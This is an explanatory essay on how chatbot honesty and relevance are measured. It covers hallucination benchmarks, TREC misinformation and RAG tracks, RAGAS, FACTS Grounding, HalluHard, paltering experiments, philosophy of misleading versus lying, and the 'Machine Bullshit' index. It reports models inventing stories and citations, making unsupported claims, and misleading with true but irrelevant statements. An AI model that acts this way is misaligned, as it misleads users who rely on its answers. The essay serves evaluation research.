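Models have improved a lot since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the harder version it launched in October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, 54. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Those two figures imply that about 22% of its replies were wrong and that its hallucination rate is about 69%.

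Among newer models, high accuracy still does not ensure that a model abstains when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on this benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but reports a hallucination rate of 59%. The rate for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%.

Artificial Analysis now uses both figures in its overall ranking of models. According to its methodology guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on the benchmark has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Kalai and colleagues wanted a prominent leaderboard like this, on which abstaining can earn credit. But Moon's results are a reason to read the ranking with care, because a model's abstention rate may depend heavily on how the prompt invites it to abstain.

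### Confident answers without a number

Most people who use a chatbot see flat or qualified statements, never probabilities. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at such answers in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its first benchmarking report on AI chatbots. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the report, they hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

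Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single answer for the whole of the United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

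Full Fact calls this a confidence problem, and in the everyday sense it is. The answers leave out a necessary qualification. For example, "You need photo ID to vote" can be true of one election and false of another, so a person who knows the rule for only one of them isn't justified in making the general claim. Calibration error would not capture these failures, because the answers include no probability to compare with the outcome. The report covers only 22 questions, so it can show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

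The charity scores answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* includes communicating uncertainty under transparency, along with citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion. A low transparency score would therefore not by itself show that an answer was overconfident.

Consistency and timeliness can also conflict. If the government changes a benefit rate on Monday and a chatbot gives the old rate all week, its answers will be wrong even though they are consistent and have a semantic entropy of zero.

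## Relevance in information retrieval and in evaluations of sourced answers

If a chatbot gives an outdated benefit rate, its answer is false but still relevant to someone who asks what the rate is. Researchers in *information retrieval*, the study of search systems, have distinguished relevance from truth for more than sixty years. They ask how well a document meets someone's need for information, and for most of that time they left readers to judge whether it was true. Many current tests of chatbots that look up and cite sources derive from their methods.

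### What makes a document relevant

Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, made relevance countable. The second series, completed in 1966, used 1,400 research papers, mostly on aerodynamics, and over 200 questions from researchers. After people judged which papers were relevant to each question, Cleverdon could compare the *recall* and *precision* of different ways of indexing the papers. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search found, and precision is the share of the papers found that were relevant.

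The Cranfield judges graded how useful a paper would be to the person asking, but judges for most later collections built on this model assessed only whether a document matched the topic. By that standard, a paper that gets a measurement wrong is as relevant as one that gets it right. A paper the reader has already read also counts as relevant, because the judge considers only the document and the question.

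William Cooper proposed a more exact account in *A Definition of Relevance for Information Retrieval* (1971). Take a yes-or-no question and a system that stores sentences. A stored sentence s is *logically relevant* if it belongs to some set M of stored sentences that entails an answer a, and that would stop entailing it if any member were removed:

s ∈ M, M ⊨ a, and M without m ⊭ a for every m in M.

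Suppose someone asks whether work on the Eiffel Tower took more than three years, and the system stores these four sentences:

- Work began in January 1887.
- Work finished in March 1889.
- The tower is made of wrought iron.
- Work took four years.

The two dates together entail that the answer is no. Neither date does so alone, so both are relevant. If the sentence about iron were added, the set would still entail the answer but would no longer be minimal. If the set did not have to be minimal, every stored sentence would be relevant to every question the system could answer.

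"Work took four years" is false but still relevant, because it entails the answer yes by itself, and entailment concerns what would follow if the premises were true. The premises in a set must be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail everything. The dates remain relevant to a reader who already knows them, since the definition depends only on the question and the stored sentences. Cooper used a separate term, *utility*, for a document's overall worth to a reader, which includes its quality, novelty and credibility.

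Few documents entail an answer, so in *Situational Relevance* (1973), Patrick Wilson also counted evidence as relevant if it only made an answer more or less likely. An item is situationally relevant to someone if, together with what they already know, it helps settle a question that matters to them. Wilson meant the situation as that person sees it, which may differ from how it really is. A false document can easily be relevant in this sense. A fact the person already knows does little to settle their question, however well it matches the topic.

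Later writers mostly stopped looking for a single definition. In *Relevance Reconsidered* (1996), Tefko Saracevic distinguished five kinds of relevance. The first is the relevance a system computes when it matches a query to documents. Topical relevance means that a document matches the query's subject. Cognitive relevance depends on what the reader already knows and on the novelty and quality of the information. Situational relevance is usefulness for the task at hand, and motivational relevance concerns the reader's goals and satisfaction.

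Stefano Mizzaro's *How Many Relevances in Information Retrieval?* (1998) describes relevance as a relation between two things at a particular time. The first is a document, a stand-in for it such as an abstract, or the information a reader gets from it. The second is the reader's underlying problem, the need as they perceive it, their request in ordinary words, or the query they type. These options give twelve combinations, and Mizzaro also distinguishes topic, task and context.

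Here is how the five accounts treat a document that is on topic but false and one that is true but already known to the reader.

| Account | On topic but false | True but already known |
|---|---|---|
| Match to topic | Relevant | Relevant |
| Cooper | Relevant if it helps to entail an answer | Relevant on the same condition |
| Wilson | Relevant if it bears on a question the reader cares about | Adds little or nothing |
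| Saracevic | Topically relevant, but may lack the quality that cognitive relevance involves | Topically relevant, but not novel |
| Mizzaro | Can fit the query without helping with the underlying problem | Fits the query, but may no longer meet the need once the reader has learned it |

None of these theories makes truth a general requirement for relevance. When they count falsity against a document, it is because a false document is less useful or of lower quality. They also give novelty more weight than it probably should have in grading a chatbot, which often has no information about what the user already knows. For grading chatbots, Cooper's definition is the closest to what people usually mean by an answer that bears on the question, though an answer that meets it may still be misleading.

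### How far assessors agree

Relevance can be hard to judge even if it is separate from truth. The best-known evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had two more assessors judge documents that one assessor had already judged for 49 TREC topics. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), she divided the number of documents that both assessors in a pair called relevant by the number that at least one of them did. This overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49 for the three pairs, and 0.30 for all three assessors together.

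The disagreement had little effect on the ranking of search systems. Voorhees used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare the rankings produced by different sets of judgments. The average was 0.94, meaning that about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Individual differences largely average out over many topics, but a bias shared by all the assessors would not, for example if they tended to mark a document irrelevant because they thought it was wrong.

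Language models also differ in their relevance judgments. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge labeled 75.9% of a pool of documents relevant, while another labeled only 49.4% relevant.

### The TREC Health Misinformation Track

A relevant web page that gives bad medical advice could harm a reader much more than an irrelevant one, which usually wastes only a few seconds. A test that rewards only relevance still gives a search system credit for finding the bad advice. TREC ran a Health Misinformation Track to address this problem. In 2021, seven groups submitted systems that searched over a billion web pages for answers to questions such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*).

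NIST's assessors recorded three things about a page:

- *usefulness*: whether a person with that question would find the page useful, on a three-point scale;
- *supportiveness*: whether the page favours the treatment, advises against it or does neither;
- *credibility*: how far the page and its source deserve trust, again on a three-point scale.

They did not judge correctness. The organisers had chosen a credible source for each question and used it to class the treatment as helpful or unhelpful. A page was correct if it favoured a helpful treatment or advised against an unhelpful one, and incorrect if it did the opposite. Ice on a burn was classed as unhelpful, so a page recommending it could be very useful but incorrect.

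TREC (2021) explains in its guidelines for assessors that misinformation causes trouble because people don't recognise it and find it useful. Assessors were therefore to judge usefulness by imagining a searcher who did not know the answer, but they used their own expert opinion to judge credibility. If a page was not useful, they skipped the other two questions, on the grounds that the searcher would ignore it.

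Because the labels are separate, if doctors changed their minds about ice, the organisers could reverse the declared answer for that question and recalculate which pages were correct without anyone rereading them. The credibility labels might need to be reviewed, since assessors could mark a page down for contradicting medical consensus. If the organisers had used a single label for "good result", they would have to discard it. The approach depends on the declared answer, and some treatments cannot be classed simply as helpful or unhelpful.

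Clarke and colleagues combined the labels into an order of preference from 12 down to −3. A very useful, correct page with excellent credibility scores 12. Pages that take no side score between 1 and 6, and useless pages score 0. Incorrect pages all score below zero, so for a question about burns, a page about gardening ranks above one that gives the wrong advice. Credibility raises the score of a correct page but lowers that of an incorrect one, so an incorrect page with excellent credibility scores −3.

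To score a system, they split this order into a list of helpful pages, best first, and a list of harmful pages, worst first. A measure called *compatibility* shows how closely the system's ranking resembles each list, with most weight on the top results. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful list and low compatibility with the harmful one. The results cover 32 questions, because the assessors ran out of time for 15 of the original 50 and found no harmful pages for three others.

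| System | Helpful | Harmful | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| baselineBM25 | 0.122 | 0.144 | Matched the words of the query |
| mdt5 | 0.203 | 0.168 | Reordered such results with language models |
| mt5 | 0.195 | 0.153 | Reordered such results with one language model |
| all_use_sup_cre | 0.137 | 0.095 | Combined models of usefulness, supportiveness and credibility |
| watgoog | 0.006 | 0.022 | Used a classifier trained on Google results |
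| vera_mt5_0.5 | about 0.298 | about 0.040 | Used the declared answer |

Among the automatic systems in the published table, mdt5 had the highest helpful and harmful scores, and watgoog had the lowest of both. Systems that are better at finding pages that address the question tend to return more helpful pages and more harmful ones. The plain word-matching baseline's results were slightly more similar to the harmful list than to the helpful one.

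The last system in the table was manual. Its makers rewrote each question to match the declared answer, then promoted pages that agreed with that answer. The manual system beat one in which people had searched for correct pages themselves. This suggests that the automatic systems' main difficulty was reliably telling which pages were right, rather than finding pages on the question.

Clarke and colleagues order their table by a single figure, the helpful score minus the harmful score. By this measure, mt5 and all_use_sup_cre look almost identical, at 0.043 and 0.042, even though mt5 had considerably higher helpful and harmful scores. Somebody choosing a search tool for patients might well prefer the less harmful one.

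The following year, assessors for TREC (2022) first judged each page's usefulness and the answer it contained, then compared the useful pages with one another.

### Combining relevance and credibility in one score

In *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017) looked for measures that cover both relevance and credibility. Ten assessors typed ten queries into Google, including "Princess Diana alive" and "UFO sightings", and rated the top five results for relevance and credibility on separate four-point scales. They were told not to let one rating influence the other.

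The results scored 0.93 on a standard measure of relevance called NDCG, and 0.48 on a measure of credibility called F-1. An assessor gave a website of daily UFO sightings the top mark for relevance and the bottom mark for credibility. For the query "Digital tv surveillance", the same assessor gave a page on connecting security cameras to a television the opposite marks. The researchers chose queries likely to attract dubious pages, so the figures are weak evidence about Google in general. The two measures are also not directly comparable, because NDCG compares the order of the results with the best possible order of the same results, so a list can score well even if none of its pages is very relevant.

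The simplest of the combined measures is a weighted average of any relevance score R and any credibility score C:

combined score = λR + (1 − λ)C,

where λ sets the importance of relevance. With equal weights, 0.93 and 0.48 give about 0.71. A list with the two scores swapped would get the same result, though one has a problem with credibility and the other with relevance. Lioma and colleagues also offer a harmonic mean, which drops further when either score is low and gives 0.63 here. It doesn't reveal which score was low.

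Another of their measures adds up the pages' relevance and credibility ratings, giving the most weight to the top results, and divides the sum by the highest total the same pages could reach in any order. One list of results for "Brexit illuminati" got 0.985 on this measure even though its credibility score was 0. If every page in a list lacks credibility, reordering the pages can't make the list more credible, so its total is already close to the highest those pages could reach.

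The choice of criteria to combine can also affect which system ranks first. Participants in the *Health Misinformation* track later used the weighted average on their own systems. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) reports that the team's best system for usefulness and credibility was its second best for correctness and credibility.

### Scoring an answer's relevance with RAGAS

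Search engines return documents, but many chatbots now write an answer from the documents they find, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). An evaluator then has to consider whether the documents are relevant, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the documents support the answer.

RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures that Es, James and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores these separately. Its measure of answer relevance works backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. A second model turns each of these questions, and the original question q, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates how similar they are:

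answer relevance = (1 ÷ n) × Σ similarity(q, qᵢ).

Suppose the question is "How long did it take to build the Eiffel Tower?" and the answer is "It took four years to build the Eiffel Tower." The question reconstructed from this answer would most likely be the one the user asked, so the answer scores close to 1. An answer of two years, or of ninety, would lead to the same question and much the same score, because the calculation does not check whether the figure is true. If the answer added several sentences about wrought iron, some of the reconstructed questions would probably be about the material, and the score would fall.

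Es and colleagues state that this measure does not account for factuality and is meant to penalise incomplete or redundant answers. They measure support with *faithfulness*, the share of an answer's statements that can be inferred from the retrieved text. A wrong answer copied from a mistaken source would pass both tests.

The RAGAS relevance score was less reliable than its faithfulness score in the original tests, which used questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. When human annotators picked the better of two answers, its scores matched their choices 95% of the time on faithfulness and 78% on answer relevance. Later versions of the software give a noncommittal reply such as "I don't know" a relevance score of zero. That is reasonable if relevance means supplying an answer, but using the score to measure honesty would penalise admissions of ignorance.

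### Relevance as an entry requirement in FACTS Grounding

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. If asked for the main risks in a company's annual report, it could reply that the report discusses several risks, which is true and fully supported but useless. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues at Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, guards against this by first checking whether the response addresses the request.

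Each of the 1,719 examples in FACTS Grounding contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. AI judges first decide whether the response adequately meets the request, and disqualify it if it does not. They then check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response must pass both checks to score, so a model gets no credit for an evasive answer that is fully supported, or for a helpful answer that contains unsupported claims.

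In the original results, disqualifying responses that did not address the request lowered the models' scores by only 1% to 5%. In the judges' opinion, most responses did address it, so the published score mainly reflected whether responses were supported. However, a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell an evasive model from one that makes things up, so the disqualification rate is worth publishing too.

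### Coverage and citation support at TREC

TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation provides the best evidence on whether systems rank differently on relevance than on support, because it publishes a score for each. In 2025, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words to broad requests, such as one about the effects of sport on society, and cited a source for each sentence (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

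To measure *coverage*, NIST's assessors edited short statements of key facts, or *nuggets*, that language models had extracted from relevant documents, and marked which were vital to a good answer. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full. Coverage is a demanding form of relevance, since an answer can stay on topic and still omit most of what the reader needs.

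To measure *citation support*, assessors compared each sentence with the first document it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one without a citation, the total is 1.5, so precision is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5.

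People scored 20 systems on both coverage and support. The table gives five of them, with weighted recall as the measure of support.

| System | Coverage | Rank | Citation support | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 1 | 0.36 | 11 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 2 | 0.37 | 10 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.16 | 14 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 16 | 0.79 | 2 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 20 | 0.84 | 1 |

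The system with the best-supported sentences had the worst coverage of the 20, and the four systems with the highest support were all among the six with the lowest coverage. But several systems did badly on both, so this was not a simple trade-off. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published tables, is close to zero (about −0.05). With only 20 systems, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative, and the assessors judged coverage on 22 requests but support on 17. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with both scores measuring one underlying quality.

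A system could get high support and low coverage by copying a few sentences from a document and citing it. A high score on both measures does not guarantee that an answer is true, either. The nuggets come from the documents, so an error in a document can become a "key fact" if the assessors miss it, and an answer that repeats the error with a citation would score higher on both.

Longer answers tend to cover more. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) already found this in the track's first year. It also found that fully automatic and mostly manual scoring ranked systems similarly (Kendall's τ of 0.783), though the two disagreed substantially on individual topics.

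### Systems at TREC in 2026

For 2026, the organisers raised the limit on answers to 1,024 words and also had people compare pairs of answers. Irankhah and colleagues found that citations are easier to correct than answers. When they used a language model to remove any citation that did not support its sentence, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 by their own automatic checks on development topics, but recall stayed at 0.731. Removing a bad citation raises precision because its score of zero is no longer counted, but the sentence remains as unsupported as before. In the answers they submitted, 24.3% of the units, which were mostly single sentences, had no citation.

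Finding relevant material did not ensure a relevant answer either. Irankhah and colleagues' search system submitted documents that scored 0.91 for the key facts they contained, on a scale that gives vital facts double weight, but the answers covered only 46% of the vital facts. The researchers attribute this partly to their method, which assembled answers from separate claims without planning the answer as a whole.

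People sometimes prefer answers that cover fewer of the vital points. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems entered by one team. Assessors compared answers from two of them with those of other teams. In the first batch of 17 requests, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol covered 89% of the vital points and one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 covered 85%, but assessors clearly preferred the GLM-5 answers, which did better on 13 of the 17 requests. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 system covered 25% of the vital points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The other system covered 75% and won six, with two ties.

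Zendel and colleagues considered whether people preferred the GLM-5 answers because they were easier to read. Those answers were easier on every request, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, but the size of the difference did not predict how strong the preference was. In a second batch, assessors wrote down the key facts before comparing answers, and they leaned the other way, though not by a statistically significant margin. The requests had also changed, so this is only weak evidence that listing the facts made people value coverage more.

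One failure shows how support and relevance can differ. The GLM-5 system had written a 922-word report on the rules for using AI in hiring. During a final review, it was told to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. It returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted this as the finished report. The citation may have been good, but the answer had zero coverage and lost all eight comparisons.

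TREC gave these teams no official scores for citation support, so the 2026 results cannot confirm the pattern from 2025. In their own development tests, Zendel and colleagues found that the GLM-5 system was weaker overall than the GPT-5.6-Sol system it was later compared with, but better on references (0.67 out of 2, against 0). The score of 0 came from only nine items, which is too few to be reliable.

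### Whether a citation exists, and whether it supports the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sources a model cites exist and whether they say what the model claimed. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming.

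An automatic judge splits the answers into claims and looks up each source on the web, reading the full text where it can. *Reference grounding* requires that the source exists and every detail of the citation is right. *Content grounding* requires that the source fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark and said its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

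These are the percentages of claims that failed each check on the research questions.

| Model | Faulty citation | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the faulty citations but was much less effective against unsupported content, especially for GPT-5.2. With search, a test that checked only whether sources exist would have rated the two models almost equal, even though GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims at nearly twice the rate of the other model. Without search, GPT-5.2 did better on both the citation check and the content check.

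Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources partly explains the gap. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. A model can therefore improve its content score by choosing sources that are easier to read. This helps users check a claim but does not make the claim more likely to be true.

Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without it. However, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose with search from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe the best systems at the end of 2026.

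The content check is also harder to automate. On more than 120 claims from ten responses, the judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. The annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time about references and 92.5% of the time about content.

The benchmark's content label still covers several different faults. A claim fails if the source contradicts it, does not address it or supports only part of it, and the label does not record which. A true claim with the wrong source also fails. In the subjects that require citations, the judge extracts only cited claims, so an uncited false statement can go unchecked, whereas at TREC an uncited sentence lowers recall. The judge also does not assess whether a claim helps to answer the question, so a model could get a perfect score with accurate, well-sourced claims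 about something else.

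## Whether a true but irrelevant answer can be dishonest

A model that answers a question with accurate, well-sourced claims about something else may have misread the question, but people who do this are sometimes hiding something. Suppose a buyer asks the seller of a used car whether the brakes are in good condition. The seller knows they are badly worn and replies, "I've just put four new tyres on it." The reply is true and the seller believes it, but the buyer may well think the brakes are fine.

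The argument that such a reply is dishonest has three premises:

1. Listeners assume that an answer bears on the question.
2. A speaker can use that assumption to plant a false belief with true words.
3. Deliberately planting a false belief is dishonest.

If speakers ever do on purpose what the second premise says they can do, then some irrelevant truths are dishonest.

The first premise is the listener's side of Grice's maxim "Be relevant", and it doesn't always hold. If the seller had replied, "My cousin lives in Leeds", the buyer would have noticed and perhaps become suspicious. The remark about the tyres is more likely to deceive because an owner who pays for new tyres probably looks after the brakes too. It is irrelevant by Cooper's definition, since it doesn't help to entail an answer about the brakes. It is slightly relevant by Wilson's definition to a buyer who knows nothing else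 about the car, because it makes good brakes a little more likely. Irrelevant truths therefore deceive best when they are not obviously irrelevant, which also makes them hard for a grader to spot.

A misleading truth can also be relevant. In a story recounted on PhilPapers, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when pursuers who did not recognise him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. Unlike the seller, he relied on his pursuers assuming that the man they wanted would not answer so calmly. A check for relevance would therefore miss his answer, although it would catch the seller's.

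### Experiments on paltering

The evidence for the second premise is good. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied *paltering*, which is actively using true statements to give a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, which is leaving a mistake uncorrected, and from lying by commission, which is saying something false.

In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer trained by the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. When the owner asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted they were commercial, claimed they were residential, or paltered, using true but misleading remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

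| What the buyer did | Owners who thought the plans were commercial | Average lowest price owners would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after owners learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true statement misled owners almost as reliably as the lie. The last two rows did not differ statistically significantly, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

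People seem more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. A sale earned a $1 bonus. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave a 30% chance of a sale. Half could instead lie, which gave an 80% chance. The others could palter by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5 °F, which gave a 60% chance. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of those offered it took it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. No participant chose between paltering and lying, so the preference is inferred from separate groups.

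In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright. Francesca Gino, one of the researchers, has since faced allegations of falsified data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say that this survey is the only part of the paper for which she helped collect data, and the fourth doesn't know. The experiments described here do not depend on the survey.

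Palterers judged their own conduct less harshly than their targets did. When 258 people took the role of either the car's seller or its buyer, sellers rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7 and buyers rated the seller at 2.5. Part of this gap may come from the wording, because Rogers and colleagues told the buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question about the engine rated themselves less ethical (2.7) than those who imagined volunteering the same remark (3.4). That fits the first premise, since someone who asks a direct question has more reason to expect an answer to it.

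### Is misleading someone dishonest, and is it as bad as lying?

The third premise needs to be qualified. A poker player who bluffs creates a false belief on purpose, but the other players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, whereas the car buyer has made no such agreement.

*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a forum post, points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the truths that make them look good. If that alone were dishonest, almost everybody would be dishonest almost all the time. Choosing which truths to tell is dishonest only when the speaker intends to create a false belief. A seller who mentions a car's new tyres first, out of pride, and then admits that the brakes are worn has not deceived anyone.

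The premise also uses a wider idea of honesty than most tests of language models do. If honesty only requires speakers to believe what they say, the seller is honest, because he believes the tyres are new. Under MASK, his reply would count as an evasion, which does not lower the honesty score. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, argues that dishonest speech need not be a lie and that ethicists have overlooked it as a separate category. That seems right about ordinary usage, since few buyers who discovered the worn brakes would call the seller honest. For measurement, though, keeping the narrow definition and recording misleading truths separately is clearer than using one score for both.

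Even if misleading is dishonest, it might be less wrong than lying. Philosophers discuss the case of a doctor whose dying patient asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed soon afterwards. The doctor could lie and say "He's fine", or mislead her with the true statement "I saw him yesterday and he was fine". Both replies would give her the same false belief for the same reason, but many people think the second is better. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is not morally preferable to lying when all else is equal, and that outside certain special contexts someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie.

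On the opposing view, speakers are responsible only for what they assert, so the seller is responsible for the claim about the tyres but not for the buyer's conclusion about the brakes. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, appeals to fairness to defend a moral difference between lying and misleading. Words have their meanings because speakers keep to a convention of truthfulness, and a liar breaks that convention while benefiting from everyone else's compliance, whereas a misleader keeps to it. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, argues that lying deserves stronger condemnation because it damages the speaker's credibility in a different way. Someone who misleads but never lies can still be relied on when they make a plain assertion.

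*Better Lie!* reverses the argument about responsibility. It holds that a misleader exploits more trust than a liar does, because he relies on the listener both to accept what he asserts and to work out what he must have meant.

Saul's case is stronger for a single deception, because the buyer with worn brakes is in the same danger whether the seller lied or misled. Webber's point matters more over a longer conversation. If the seller is willing to mislead but not to lie, a buyer who asks "And the brakes?" can force the seller to admit the problem or avoid the question.

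### Four ways of not answering

Irrelevant material can enter an answer in several ways, and they differ in how likely they are to deceive.

| Response | What the seller might say | Likely effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "Good brakes matter, and I service the car every spring. The front pads are nearly worn out." | Learns the truth, after some delay |
| Changing the subject | "I've just put four new tyres on it." | May assume the brakes are fine, or notice the gap |
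| Answering an easier question | "They passed their inspection last March." | Probably thinks he has his answer |
| Openly declining | "I'd rather not say. Have a mechanic look at them." | Knows that he doesn't know |

Padding is mostly a nuisance, though too much of it can make the buyer miss the sentence that matters. Answering an easier question is the most deceptive of the four, because the reply has the form of an answer and concerns the right part of the car. It is also easy to do innocently, since someone who hasn't thought about how much brakes can wear in a year might cite the inspection in good faith.

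Openly declining to answer withholds as much information as changing the subject, but it doesn't create a false belief. It becomes dishonest only if the stated reason is false. A seller who says "I don't know" about brakes he has just inspected is lying, and so is a model that claims ignorance of something it believes it knows. A test that scores only whether the answer was useful would give the same mark to an open refusal and a true but irrelevant remark about the tyres.

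### Bullshit and indifference to truth

Suppose instead that the seller has no idea what state the brakes are in and talks about the tyres because it sounds good. He isn't trying to make the buyer believe anything he knows to be false, so the argument above doesn't clearly apply to him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this *bullshit* in a 1986 essay. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, a bullshitter pays it no attention, though what he says may be true. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", by passing himself off as someone telling us how things are. Webber ranks bullshit as worse than misleading but not as bad as lying.

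Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They separated "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. In their view, a system built to produce convincing text produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has a mind.

Fisher (2024) replied that a thing without a mind may not be able to say anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and nobody accuses it of not caring about the truth. She therefore defines bullshit without mentioning attitudes. A model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a claim it has not assessed for truth. On this definition, models can bullshit but need not. When she asked ChatGPT in October 2023 about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond,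 it invented an elaborate story. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of such an incident. The two answers illustrate her distinction, but they are weak evidence that the system changed, since chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the earlier replies, including Fisher's, never fully answered Hicks and colleagues on their own terms, and that the original critique has implausible implications. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article for Times Higher Education, Routledge asks for concepts aimed at specific types of bad output instead of a blanket judgement. That is a fair complaint about "bullshit" as a label for everything a model writes, because the label would cover a correct answer, an invented citation and an evasive remark about tyres, just as "hallucination"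 does in the broadest taxonomies. An experiment can address the narrower question of whether a particular model's claims depend on what it believes.

### The *Machine Bullshit* study

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this directly. For each of many statements, they took the probability p that a model assigned to the statement when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and recorded whether the model told a user that it was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their *Bullshit Index* is

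BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model considers two statements 90% likely to be true and two others 10% likely.

| Statements the model calls true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two it believes | 1 | 0 |
| The two it disbelieves | −1 | 0 |
| One of each | 0 | 1 |
| Both it believes and one it disbelieves | 0.58 | 0.42 |

An honest model and a consistent liar both score 0, because what each says depends entirely on what it believes, but the sign of r distinguishes them. A model that called all four statements true would have no score, because the correlation is undefined when the claims don't vary.

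The index is also blind to paltering. A model that asserts only what it believes scores close to 0 however selectively it chooses its truths. Liang and colleagues therefore had an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of bullshit in the text itself:

- *empty rhetoric*, fluent language that adds no substance;
- *weasel words*, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement;
- *paltering*, true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks;
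- *unverified claims*, confident assertions without evidence.

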